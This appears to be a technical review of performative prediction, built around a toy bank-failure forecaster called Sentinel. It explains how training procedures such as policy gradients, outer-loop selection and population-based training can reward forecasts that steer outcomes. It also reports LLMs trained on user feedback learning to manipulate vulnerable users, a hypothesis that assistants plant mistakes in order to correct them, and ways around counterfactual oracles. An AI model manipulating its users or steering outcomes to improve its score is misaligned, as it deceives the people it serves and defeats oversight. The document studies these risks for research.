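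Mendler-Dünner and colleagues extend the convergence result to stochastic gradient descent that updates on one example at a time and deploys the new model immediately. Under the same condition on ε, the model's squared distance from the stable model falls in proportion to 1/k after k updates, the same rate as on fixed data. Finnveden was unsure whether SGD would find self-fulfilling forecasts online, and this result shows that it can, although it does so without comparing them with one another. The theorem also assumes that the loss is strongly convex in the parameters (bowl-shaped, with a minimum amount of curvature), which is not true of large neural networks.

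Two 2026 papers study what happens outside these conditions. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* shows that just past the threshold, finding a stable model is in general as hard as finding Nash equilibria in games, for which an efficient method is unlikely to exist. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo avoid this obstacle by not requiring a single stable model. They run an ordinary online method such as gradient descent and then pick at random among all the versions it produced. For convex losses, this mixture becomes stable as training goes on, however strongly or abruptly the predictions affect the data, meaning that no single model would have done noticeably better on the data that the whole sequence of versions generated.

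A stable mixture can still forecast badly. In the cycling example, if engineers retrain on the entire history instead of the latest outcome, the forecasts settle close to 50% while the event keeps switching between happening and not happening. No constant forecast would have done better on that record. But each forecast fully determined its outcome, so each one was off by about 50 points. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, a second paper by Farina and Perdomo (2026), shows how to reach a stable mixture while deploying exponentially fewer models than earlier methods needed.

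A different problem arises when predictions determine which outcomes are observed. A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, so the model it uses to approve loans also determines which repayment data the next model is trained on. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) find in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that retraining only on the observed cases can undermine the guarantee of convergence. Their alternative objective keeps retraining within a bounded distance of the true stable point.

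Retraining can converge even when predictions strongly influence outcomes, according to Hardt's *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026). Hardt assumes that the average outcome is αf* + βh, where h is the prediction in use, β is the strength of its influence, and αf* is a "stable signal" that doesn't depend on the model. This β is not the β in the convergence condition. Sentinel fits this form with a stable signal of 0.2 and β = 0.6, so its stable forecast is 0.2/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5. When β is 1 or more, plain retraining won't converge, but adding a large enough penalty on the size of predictions makes it converge to a prediction proportional to the stable signal.

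Under Hardt's assumptions, engineers could calculate the stable forecast without waiting for successive forecasts to settle. Three successive forecasts of 90%, 74% and 64.4% give the influence, (0.644 − 0.74)/(0.74 − 0.90) = 0.6. The signal is then 0.74 − 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.2, and the stable forecast is 0.2/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5, or 50%. This method fails if depositors' reactions change from year to year.

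Hardt concludes that if clicks on a platform are 90% due to its own ranking and 10% due to quality, repeated retraining will eventually settle on a ranking by quality. This is more reassuring for a ranking, where only the order matters, than for a probability. Sentinel's stable forecast is two and a half times its signal, and the excess comes from failures that the forecasts help to cause.

### A learner that assumes it has no influence

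None of these procedures requires the model to represent its own effects. A reader of Demski's story showed this with a simple example. Each round has two possible outcomes, A and B. If the machine predicts A, A happens 99% of the time. If it predicts B, B always happens. The machine is built on the assumption that its predictions make no difference and that A has a fixed but unknown probability p. It estimates p from past rounds and draws each prediction at random from that estimate. A machine might sample this way when asked for a film or a speech, where listing the probability of every possibility would be impractical.

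If the machine predicts A with frequency p, A happens with frequency 0.99p. The record therefore always contains slightly fewer As than the machine predicted, so its estimate of A's frequency drifts down. The estimate is stable only at p = 0, where the machine always predicts B and is always right. The machine converges on this perfectly self-fulfilling prediction even though its model of the world doesn't include any.

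The drift can be extremely slow. A machine that estimated p from each large batch of new rounds alone would halve its estimate in 69 batches. If the machine instead averages over its whole history, as a Bayesian learner does, its expected estimate after n rounds falls in proportion to n^(−0.01), so halving it takes about 10³⁰ times as many rounds. In practice, the outcomes of the early rounds, which are largely chance, would determine this machine's predictions.

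Always predicting B also makes the machine right as often as possible, but a small change to the example shows that the training does not maximize accuracy. Suppose B comes true only 98% of the time after the machine predicts it. A then happens with frequency 0.02 + 0.97p, where p is the fraction of the time the machine predicts A. The machine settles where it predicts A two-thirds of the time and B one-third, although it would be right most often if it always predicted A.

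### Retraining on a model's own outputs

Language models affect their future data more directly than Sentinel does, because people publish the models' output. Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, study a model that labels some of its successor's training examples. In each round, people label m new examples and the current model labels k. Developers then add both sets to the existing dataset and train again.

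The effect on the data depends on how the model turns probabilities into outputs. Suppose a dataset contains photographs of female health workers, two-thirds labeled "nurse" and one-third "doctor", and nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two. A model that always gives its most probable label will label every new photograph "nurse". If it labels as many new photographs as the dataset already held, the share labeled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%. A model that samples labels from its probabilities keeps the share at 67%.

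Taori and Hashimoto prove that if a newly trained model's outputs differ from its training data by at most δ on some measure, such as the share of nurses, the total drift never exceeds

((m + k)/m) × δ,

provided that the error doesn't grow with the size of the dataset. When models supply 80% of the new labels the multiplier is 5, and when they supply half it is 2.

They then ran the loop on real models. An image classifier stayed close to its original data. Half of its images showed dogs, and after about 90 rounds with 80% model-made labels, the share it called dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. Its accuracy improved because the dataset had grown. A model that labelled people in photographs was much less stable. For activities in which 70% of the people in the data were female, it predicted female 90% of the time at first and 97% of the time after 16 rounds with the same mixture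 of labels.

The researchers compared two ways of generating text with GPT-2, using the average number of quotation marks per passage as a rough sign of repetitive text. With sampling, the average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6 over the rounds. With beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7. Training the beam-search model until it had almost memorised its data brought the final average down to 0.8 but made its writing less coherent.

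The repetition in the beam-search loop came from the search for probable continuations. The sampling model had the same kind of training and much less repetition. Repetitive text is easy to predict, but no update rewarded the model for making its own future data easier, because at each round the loss compared its predictions with text that already existed.

Hardt gives a simple account of the loop for language models. Let λ be the share of the training text that the previous model wrote, with the rest coming from a stable source of real text. If each new model fits its data perfectly, then

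(new model's error) = λ × (previous model's error),

where the error is the difference between the model's probabilities and those of the real source. If one line of models had written all the AI text in the 24% of web pages that Visokay and colleagues estimate, and those pages supplied 24% of the words, an error would shrink to 24% of its size in the next model and to about 6% in the one after. The two-outcome machine obeys the same equation with λ = 0.99 and a "real source" that always produces B.

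When developers keep all their old data, the error shrinks much more slowly, as it did for that machine. If a fifth of the text added each round is real, the error after t rounds is roughly proportional to t^(−0.2), so about a quarter of it remains after 1,000 rounds. If developers instead replaced all the data each round with new text in the same proportions, 11% would remain after ten rounds.

With no real text, λ is 1 and the model in Hardt's equation never changes. Actual models can do worse, because they learn from finite samples. A word with a probability of 0.1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 1,000 words, and a model that learned only from that sample might never produce it again. Over many generations, such disappearances contribute to what researchers call model collapse. Hardt notes that earlier studies found such degeneration when models were repeatedly trained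 on generated text, and that others found fresh or accumulated real data can prevent it. His equation assumes unlimited samples, so it can't show how much real text is enough.

### Which self-model does online training reward?

In the archive, the input s, which records whether Sentinel's forecast will be published, was always 0, so training never adjusted φ, the parameter that lets the forecast depend on s. In online data s is sometimes 1, so training can adjust φ. Suppose that 30% of banks fail when Sentinel keeps its forecast secret, and that a fraction f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p fail when it publishes a forecast p. Ordinary updates on a mixture of both cases bring the secret forecasts to 30% and the published ones to 50%, which requires φ = 0.847. Sentinel now has a working representation of one fact about its own situation, namely whether its forecast will be published.

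A lower loss is no longer a safe guide to what training rewards, since ordinary updates lead the published forecast to its highest expected loss. They reward agreement between a forecast and the outcomes that follow it. Over many kinds of bank, Sentinel has to output a p that equals f(p) for each one. If a bank has a basic risk b and its depositors respond to forecasts with strength u, so that f(p) = b + up, the right output is

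p = b/(1 − u).

A network could learn this formula from the balance sheets and outcomes without representing a forecaster, just by learning that banks with nervous depositors fail more often. Another network might represent Sentinel's announcements, estimate how depositors will react, and search for a forecast that remains true after the reaction. If both give the same forecasts, ordinary training does not favor either one.

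The two mechanisms produce different forecasts when the situation changes. For a bank with b = 0.1 and u = 0.4, the accurate forecast is 17%. Suppose newspapers then start printing Sentinel's forecasts on their front pages, and u rises to 0.8. A Sentinel that had only learned a pattern for this kind of bank would still publish 17%, and 23% of such banks would fail. Yearly retraining would raise the forecast to 23%, then 29%, then 33%, closing a fifth of the remaining gap to 50% each time. A Sentinel that represented its own influence, and had information about the newspaper coverage, could publish 50% immediately, and ordinary updates would not change that forecast. If changes like this were frequent and varied, training would favour the more general mechanism. Depositors might well prefer the slower one, because publishing 50% immediately would cause more than twice as many failures in the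 first year.

Such a network seems to need its forecast in order to compute its forecast, and limited self-prediction could help with this. In the example with a slope of 0.6, suppose Sentinel guesses from its past record that it will publish 60%. It can calculate that 56% of such banks would then fail, so it can publish 56% instead, which is closer to the accurate 50%. Repeating this step a few times inside the network would bring the forecast closer still. This needs only the coarse kind of self-description that Maxwell expected.

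Identifying itself helps a model predict only if its inputs don't already include the connection between the forecast and its audience. Sentinel's engineers supply s and u, so an economist with the same figures could calculate the same answer. A language model that writes forecasts from a set of documents may have to infer from them that readers will see the text it is producing. If training continued on the outcomes of those forecasts, that inference would improve the model's predictions, and ordinary gradient descent could reinforce the inference without reinforcing any attempt to choose the outcome.

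## Which training procedures reward influencing the data?

An ordinary online update does not reward Sentinel for influencing an outcome, because it holds the outcome constant when computing the slopes. Many other procedures let Sentinel publish a forecast, record how well it scored, and make high-scoring behaviour more common. The score includes any effect the forecast had on depositors, so these procedures reward influence that improves the score, even if nobody designed them to.

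Training procedures can reward influencing the data only when outcomes come after forecasts. In the archive of ten banks, the outcomes are already fixed, so even a random search through possible forecasts would settle on 70%.

### Training on realised scores

A policy gradient is a reinforcement learning method that samples an action and then changes the probability of that action according to its reward. Suppose Sentinel chooses between publishing 50% and publishing 100%, and its reward is minus the squared error. If a fraction f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p of banks fail after a forecast p, the expected losses are 0.25 and 0.20, as before. If Sentinel publishes 100% with probability π = sigmoid(θ), the average update to θ is proportional to

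π(1 − π)(0.25 − 0.20) = 0.05π(1 − π).

This is positive for every π between 0 and 1, so Sentinel drifts towards always publishing the false 100%. The program doesn't need a formula for f, because the rewards already reflect the depositors' reactions.

Value learning also arrives at the performatively optimal forecast. It estimates the average reward for each possible forecast and chooses the forecast with the highest estimate. Treutlein and Hudson point out that each estimate converges to the forecast's expected score, including the effect of the forecast's own influence. Convergence may be slow, because the squared error of a 100% forecast is either 0 or 1. Sentinel would have to publish about 256 such forecasts before the standard error of their average squared error fell to half the 0.05 gap.

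A cruder reward, such as one point for every prediction that comes true, has the same flaw. If Sentinel can announce only "will fail" (100%) or "will survive" (0%), each announcement comes true 80% of the time, so Sentinel gets the same average reward for pushing the bank towards failure as for helping it survive. If panic affected the bank slightly more than relief did, announcing failure would get the higher reward.

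Uesato and colleagues proposed decoupled approval in 2020 as a countermeasure for reinforcement learning. The system samples two actions independently, carries out one, and asks for feedback on the other, so an action that influences the person giving feedback can't systematically raise its own score. Treutlein and Hudson describe this as a stop-gradient in front of the approval signal.

### Selection around ordinary training

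Training can also reward a model for influencing its data when every update is ordinary gradient descent, if something outside those updates selects between models based on their results.

| Procedure | What it does with a realised result | Can the inner updates be ordinary gradient descent? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | Makes well-scored outputs more probable | No, it replaces them |
| Value learning | Raises or lowers the estimated value of an output | No, it replaces them |
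| Random or evolutionary search | Keeps or copies the parameters that scored best | Yes, between rounds of selection |
| Hyperparameter search | Keeps the training settings whose models scored best | Yes |
| Developers choosing a version | Keep the model that did best in use | Yes |

Hyperparameters, such as the step size, are settings that engineers choose, rather than values learned in training. Suppose three Sentinels differ only in step size. Each starts at 90% and forecasts for ten rounds. After each round, it gets an ordinary update averaged over many banks.

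| Step size | Forecast in round ten | Mean live loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.245 |
| 0.01 | 87% | 0.220 |
| 0 | 90% | 0.218 |

A search that scored Sentinels on live loss would pick the one with a step size of zero, which never learns, because learning would move it to the accurate forecast and raise its loss. If the search scored them on the archive instead, it would reject that Sentinel, because only the ones that learn get closer to 70%. Treutlein and Hudson point out more generally that a search for learning algorithms, scored on the loss accumulated over an episode, favors algorithms that take their own influence into account.

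Developers can run this kind of search without thinking of it as training. Suppose the regulator tries a version that publishes 50% in one region and a version that publishes 100% in another, then keeps whichever had the lower squared error. The false version, which publishes 100%, wins about 68% of the time with ten troubled banks in each region and about 87% of the time with a hundred. One such choice is weak selection, but a company that makes it every month for years is running a slow evolutionary search.

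The regulator could avoid this by publishing one version's forecasts and scoring both versions on the same banks. If it published the 50% forecasts, half the banks would fail, and the unpublished 100% forecasts would have a loss of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the published ones. If it published the 100% forecasts, 80% of banks would fail, and an unpublished version that forecast 80% would have a lower loss.

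Treutlein and Hudson find the same division in the theory of regret, which measures how much worse a forecaster did than the best alternative. Low regret requires accurate forecasts if the alternatives are scored on the outcomes that the forecaster's own predictions produced, but performatively optimal forecasts if each alternative is scored on the outcomes it would have produced itself. They also model a market whose traders jointly set the forecast, and show that its equilibria are close to fixed points when each trader has little weight. The economist in Demski's story pictured the machine's insides as a prediction market, and this result limits the economist's worry to markets where a few strategies dominate.

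### Two tests for hidden incentives

David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike tested this kind of selection in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. In their terms, an incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and experience, the learner would acquire that behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way. For example, every supervised learner would score better by fitting the test questions, but developers hide that incentive by withholding those questions from training.

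Hiding an incentive doesn't forbid the behaviour, which may still happen by accident. The researchers often prefer to hide the incentive. They don't want a system that resists every change in people's preferences, because some of those changes come from good arguments.

The outer loop was population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. After every T steps, it judged each learner only on the last of those steps, replaced the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, and randomly perturbed the hyperparameters. Because population-based training copies parameters as well as hyperparameters, it can spread a particular bad prediction directly.

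In the supervised test, a learner with no inputs predicts two numbers, both of which average zero. The first always has a variance of 1. The second has a variance of σ², but is exactly zero if the learner predicted above 0.5 for the first number in the previous round. Predicting zero for both numbers minimizes the expected squared error in the current round. Predicting just over 0.5 for the first number adds about 0.25 to that error but removes σ² from the next round's. With σ² = 1, a learner that always predicts zero has an average total squared error of 2 per round, while one that influences the data by always predicting just over 0.5 for the first number has about 1.25. A learner fails the test to the extent that its predictions for the first number go above 0.5.

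The reinforcement learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move.

| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last round | 0 | +½ |
| Defected last round | −1 | −½ |

Defecting raises the agent's reward now by ½ and lowers its reward in the next round by 1. The agent is supposed to care only about the present reward, so it passes the test by defecting. Its policy is a single parameter that sets the probability of defecting. The inner loop trains this parameter with REINFORCE, a standard policy gradient method, and gives no weight to future rewards.

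The learners almost never failed either test without the outer loop, but they often did with population-based training. They failed more often with larger populations and with shorter intervals, as the researchers had predicted. Short intervals give the outer loop more chances to intervene, and large populations are more likely to contain an unusually far-sighted learner for it to copy. Evan Hubinger later wrote code to replicate parts of the prisoner's dilemma experiment.

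The policy gradient rewarded Sentinel's false forecast but doesn't reward cooperation here, which fits Demski's distinction between two kinds of manipulation. Sentinel's influence increased the reward for the same forecast, whereas the benefit of cooperating comes a round later, and REINFORCE without future rewards leaves it out.

### Why a one-step score can reward a later benefit

Population-based training failed even when T was 1, so that the outer loop covered only a single round. The outer loop's longer timescale therefore can't explain all the failures, and Krueger and colleagues propose a second mechanism, a correlation between a learner's policy and its situation. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it is probably benefiting from that now.

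Suppose an agent cooperates with probability c in every round. Its average reward is

c − c/2 − ½ = (c − 1)/2.

The first c comes from the previous move, and the −c/2 is the reward lost by cooperating now. When agents are compared on a single round, those with a higher c do better on average, with −0.05 at c = 0.9 against −0.45 at c = 0.1. The inner loop treats the previous move as fixed, so it responds only to the −c/2 term, which has a slope of −½. Selection between agents responds to the full slope of +½, which also includes the +1 from the data-shift term.

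The paper gives a small example with five agents, an interval of one step and no inner loop. All five cooperate until agent 1 switches to defecting. Each copy replaces an agent's policy but leaves its last move unchanged. The paper traces the first two rounds, and the rest follow from the same rules.

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3–5 | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, +½ | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 2 becomes a defector |
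| 2 | Defects, −½ | Defects, +½ | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 copies agent 2, no change |
| 3 | Defects, −½ | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 becomes a cooperator |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 copies a cooperator, no change |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 2 becomes a cooperator |
| 6 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, −1 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 2 copies a cooperator, no change |
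| 7 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | None needed |

Defection spreads once and then dies out, although the outer loop never adds up rewards over time. But the example starts with a population of cooperators. In a population of defectors, a single agent that switched to cooperating would get −1 in its first round and be the first removed.

A separate test of the timescale explanation replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE on the summed reward of the last T steps. This also produced cooperation, but only when T was greater than 1. So either mechanism can reveal the incentive without the other.

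None of this required a self-model. An agent whose policy is one number can't represent its past moves, its future or itself, and the outer loop simply copied whichever numbers had done well. In a richer task, a self-model could become a useful means to the same end. For a bank with basic risk b and depositor sensitivity u, ordinary updates reward the accurate forecast, b/(1 − u), but a policy gradient on squared error rewards

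p = (2b − u)/(2 − 4u)

when u is below ½ and the result lies between 0 and 1. For b = 0.36 and u = 0.4, the accurate forecast is 60% and the rewarded one is 80%. As with the accurate forecast, a network that could work out who would read its figures would adapt faster to a changing audience, but here training would reward using that knowledge to steer.

### Cooperation from Q-learning

The correlation can also mislead a learner that has no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues set Q-learning, a form of value learning, to ignore future rewards. Their agent kept a running average of the reward that followed each action and chose the action with the higher average, except for the 10% of the time when it acted at random. It still cooperated in 80–90% of rounds in 3 of 5 runs.

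The cause is a cycle between mostly cooperating and mostly defecting. While the agent mostly cooperates, it defects by chance in about 1 round in 20, and those defections earn an average reward of 0.45 because they usually follow cooperation. The agent's estimate for defecting rises until it exceeds the estimate for cooperating, and the agent switches. Now nearly every defection follows another defection and the average reward is −0.45, so the estimate for defecting falls quickly and the agent switches back. The researchers found both estimates near −0.07. At that level, one round of the defecting phase lowers the estimate for defecting about as much as 14 rounds of the cooperating phase raise it. By this rough calculation, the agent spends about 93% of its time in the cooperating phase, which roughly fits the observed rate.

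The result depended on how the runs started, though. The researchers gave each agent one artificial memory of defecting after a defection, and set its first situation as one that followed cooperation. Without such a start, the agents always learned to defect. In the full set of 30 runs, which included the original five, 10 agents mostly cooperated. Extending runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000 didn't remove the cooperation, but the paper doesn't prove that it would last forever.

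Economists have since studied a similar cycle between separate learners. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) analyses two independent Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma. When one player gains unexpectedly by defecting, both eventually defect, which lowers the estimated value of defecting for both. Their estimates for cooperating hardly change meanwhile, because neither cooperates often. The two sets of estimates become linked without any communication, which the paper calls "spontaneous coupling" and describes as a form of collusion. This result supports the mechanism but doesn't replicate the one-agent test.

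### A simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues then built a toy news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, the recommender puts one article at the top, and the user clicks on something. Showing an article makes that type of user more interested in its topic. It also changes how often such users return, depending on how much they like what they see. A small neural network learns by ordinary gradient descent to predict the click, and the site samples the top article from those predictions.

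The experiment consisted of 20 trials of 20 learners each, with and without population-based training, using matched random starting conditions. The outer loop only copied learners, every ten steps, according to their accuracy. With population-based training, accuracy improved faster, users' interests shifted faster and further overall, and the mix of users shifted faster. After a few hundred steps, most sites had only one type of user left.

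Some of that drift would happen under any recommender, since the simulation builds it in. To isolate the effect of selection, the researchers compared learners at the same accuracy. Below about 60% accuracy, population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training, and above that it caused more. They conclude that only fairly strong predictors can exploit the incentive. Matching on accuracy doesn't fully isolate the effect, because driving away all but one type of user can itself make a learner accurate. The pattern held only when the users began roughly evenly mixed and the mix of users could change faster than their interests.

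The paper's proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that cooperates still loses ½, but the benefit of 1 goes to the next learner in that copy, which competes with it for survival. Context swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training. With it, no Q-learning run still cooperated most of the time. The main exception was population-based training with ten learners and an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

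Context swapping didn't work in the recommender. It had little effect on drift when combined with population-based training, and mainly slowed learning otherwise. Krueger and colleagues think the method was unsuitable there because the copies of the site diverge, so a good recommendation on one may be bad on another. Swapping also doesn't help when a forecast changes its own outcome. If Sentinel publishes a 100% chance of failure and this causes the bank to fail, Sentinel gets its low loss before anyone can move it to another country.

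### Looking for the effect in language models

*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs*, a later post by one of the paper's authors, proposes giving the prisoner's dilemma test to language models but reports no results. A consequence-blind system doesn't choose outputs for their effects. The post predicts that training on recorded text will produce such a system, but lists ways it might not. For example, the model might contain an inner optimiser or simply imitate the goal-directed people in the text.

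Applying the test to a finished language model raises two difficulties. The test evaluates learning algorithms, while a finished language model has to be told the goal. Also, a model that cooperated with its future self might be imitating a person who would. A commenter called this a central obstacle, and one suggestion was to use an invented language so different from the training text that imitation couldn't explain the result.

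The clearest evidence on language models comes from rewarding them directly for users' reactions. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained models on the approval of simulated users and found that the models learned to manipulate those users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with the rest. This shows that reinforcement learning can reward manipulation when models can influence the feedback, but the training had no prediction loss, so it doesn't replicate the supervised test.

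Language model development as a whole may act as an outer loop, but this is less certain. *AI mistake seeding*, an online post, proposes that this process might teach assistants to make small errors that they are later rewarded for correcting. Suppose developers repeatedly have a model write conversations, discard the poor replies, and train on the rest. At first, this selects against a style that plants mistakes. But the mistakes also appear in the next round's prompts, where selection favors a habit of correcting them. The post presents this as a hypothesis, without evidence.

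The mechanism is possible but needs strong rewards for correction. Suppose 90% of straightforward replies survive each round, while mistake-planting replies survive 75% of the time when the prompt contains no mistake and 95% of the time when it does. The two styles survive at the same rate only when three-quarters of the prompts contain a mistake. If mistake-planting replies start as a quarter of the total, their share will normally shrink well before mistakes can become that common.

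### An oracle that nobody reads

In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Stuart Armstrong proposed a way to remove the reward for influence. A random device occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone, which Armstrong calls an erasure, and a program scores the hidden answer once the outcome is known. When people do read the answer, the oracle's score does not depend on it, so influencing them cannot raise the score.

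If 30% of banks fail when Sentinel keeps its forecast secret, this scheme makes 30% the best forecast under ordinary updates, policy gradients and evolutionary search. But once Sentinel publishes 30%, the chance of failure becomes 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 38%, so the forecast is 8 percentage points too low. In general, if q is the chance of failure without publication, the error is the difference between f(q) and q. More training can't remove this error, because the scheme never scores Sentinel on a bank whose depositors have seen its forecast. Depositors may still prefer this oracle, since publishing 50%, the forecast that stays accurate when published, would cause half the banks to fail.

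Hiding answers has other drawbacks. If the device hides one answer in fifty, Sentinel can train on only a fiftieth of its forecasts, and the regulator gets no forecast for those banks. In *Contest*, a call for questions to put to such an oracle, Armstrong accepts that people lose the freedom to ask whatever they like or to clarify terms in a long discussion. The answer may also mean nothing to its readers, because it describes a world in which nobody read it. He still thinks a surprising amount of useful work is possible.

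The design doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked whether a sequence predictor would work in place of a reward maximiser. Armstrong (2019) replied in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that it would, as long as the training keeps the same counterfactual structure.

Critics have looked for ways around the erasure. In a discussion titled *Oracle paper*, a reader imagined an oracle that gives the same manipulative answer to every question until somebody reads it and gives the oracle the maximum reward. Armstrong replied that the reward is episodic and the episode ends before anyone reads the answer, so the oracle has nothing to gain from what follows. This protects the design only if training produces a system that does not optimize for later episodes, and an outer loop can easily undermine that, as population-based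 training showed. If the regulator kept whichever version of the oracle seemed most accurate in public use, the reward for influence would return. A contributor to *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* liked the idea of scoring only unread answers but was not convinced that it removes the incentive to manipulate.

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that counterfactual oracles can be much safer to the extent that the scheme makes them blind to consequences, but that this depends on the exact counterfactual, how the model represents it, and whether other oracles are operating. It adds that some counterfactuals engineers don't know how to implement are safer than the ones they do.

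A second oracle can undo the protection that comes from hiding forecasts. Suppose two regulators each run a Sentinel, with separate random devices, and depositors react to whichever forecast they see. When one Sentinel's forecast p is hidden, depositors usually still see the rival forecast r, so p is scored against 0.2 + 0.6r. Likewise, r is usually scored against 0.2 + 0.6p when it is hidden. Both settle near 50%, the same forecast that open publication would have produced. If the influence function had several fixed points, the pair could settle at a ruinous one. Using the same random draw for both Sentinels would restore the protection, if the regulators knew about each other and agreed to it.

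### Rewarding text that improves a prediction

Developers have also begun to reward a language model's own text for its effect on the model's next prediction. The text affects that prediction by becoming part of the model's input, not by influencing other people.

In Quiet-STaR, a 2024 method from Eric Zelikman and colleagues, a model reads ordinary text and writes a short hidden "thought" after each token. It then predicts the words that follow, mixing its predictions with and without the thought. REINFORCE rewards a thought for making the true next words more probable than other thoughts sampled at the same place do on average. This training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 5.9% to 10.9% on school mathematics problems and from 36.3% to 47.2% on common-sense questions, without any training on those tasks.

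Reinforcement Pre-Training, which Qingxiu Dong and colleagues introduced in 2025, has a model reason at length before naming the next token and rewards it for matching the recorded text. This reward isn't a proper scoring rule, because it favors always naming the most likely token over naming tokens in proportion to their probabilities. If the next word is "today" 60% of the time and "tomorrow" 40%, a model that always names "today" is right 60% of the time, while one that names the two words in those proportions is right 52% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, from the same year, extends the idea to longer stretches of text and uses another model to judge whether the prediction matches.

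Ali Hatamizadeh and colleagues' RLP, also from 2025, keeps the probabilities. Its reward for a thought is

log p(next word | text, thought) − log p̄(next word | text),

where p̄ is a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without a thought. If the thought raises the probability of the recorded word from 20% to 50%, the reward is 0.92. If the thought lowers it to 10%, the reward is −0.69.

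In all these methods, a thought changes what the model reads before it predicts the next word, and the thought has no recorded target to match. Training therefore rewards the kind of message that teacher forcing ruled out. In the Fibonacci example, the model could write 34 in a thought and add it later. The document itself is fixed, so a thought cannot make the next word easier to predict by changing that word.

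Most of what makes a thought useful has nothing to do with the model that wrote it. A worked sum or a list of possible meanings would help any competent reader. Some self-knowledge could also help, because a thought adds little if the model would have predicted the word anyway. A model that could tell where its unaided guess was likely to be poor could use its thoughts there. That would be a coarse kind of self-prediction, but trial and error could produce the same behavior through a habit such as pausing before numbers. Better benchmark scores don't distinguish self-prediction from habit. Giving one model's thoughts to another would be more informative. If both models improve equally, the thoughts contain information about the text. If only the model that wrote them improves, training has fitted them to its own way of reading, though this wouldn't require the model to represent itself as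 their reader.

RLP's baseline creates the kind of incentive that Krueger and colleagues studied. A model that became worse at predicting without thoughts would gradually lower p̄, so its later thoughts would earn larger rewards for the same accuracy. No single update reinforces lowering p̄, because p̄ is a constant when the program computes the reward. An outer search that kept the runs with the highest average reward would select for it, but one that compared the runs' final predictions on the same held-out text would not.

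## Can a model trained on fixed data make self-fulfilling predictions once in use?

Suppose the engineers train Sentinel on the archive, freeze its parameters, and let the regulator publish its forecasts. Training never rewarded Sentinel for forecasts that cause what they predict, but depositors can still read a forecast and act on it.

A forecast can come to match its outcome in two ways. People can move the outcome towards the forecast, or the model can adjust the forecast to match what people will do after reading it. Both can happen with a frozen model, and the first can happen even if the model has learned nothing about forecasters.

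### A prognosis that withholds treatment

Hospitals use statistical models to predict how patients will fare, and sometimes reserve a scarce or burdensome treatment for those with good prospects. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that such a model can seem to perform better while patients do worse. In its hypothetical example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients but wants to treat fewer because the side effects are severe. Researchers use the centre's records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. The centre then stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours because they die sooner, even though those tumours are the ones that respond to radiotherapy.

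Suppose 100 patients have fast-growing tumours and 100 have slow-growing ones, and radiotherapy raises survival from 20% to 40% in the first group but has no effect in the second.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survivors, slow-growing | Survivors, fast-growing | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

AUC is a common measure of how well a model separates two groups. It is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counted as half. Here it rises because the new policy kills 20 people whom the model had ranked low.

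AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients. Checking calibration would reveal a change, since the model forecast 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% of them now survive. But a model also loses calibration when it improves outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both on the old records and after deployment either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference.

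AUC can even fall because a model has helped patients. Suppose 30% of high-risk patients and 10% of low-risk patients would have heart attacks without treatment, and doctors use a model to identify the high-risk group and give them a drug that halves their risk. If the groups are equal in size, AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the drug has brought the groups' risks closer together.

Retraining the cancer model on the new records would hide the damage. The new version would forecast 20% for fast-growing tumours, the centre would keep withholding treatment, and the forecast would be right. In performative prediction terms, the model would be stable. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives randomly chosen caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Their proofs cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no characteristic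 and a hospital that used to treat either everyone or no one.

### Belief in accurate forecasters

The cancer model can't adjust its forecast to its readers. A model with broader knowledge might, because its training data may describe forecasters and the people who consult them. Maxwell argued that a predictor can't allow for its own forecast, because the forecast doesn't exist until the predictor has finished. His follow-up post, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* (2019), describes several ways around this problem, none of which requires the predictor to identify itself.

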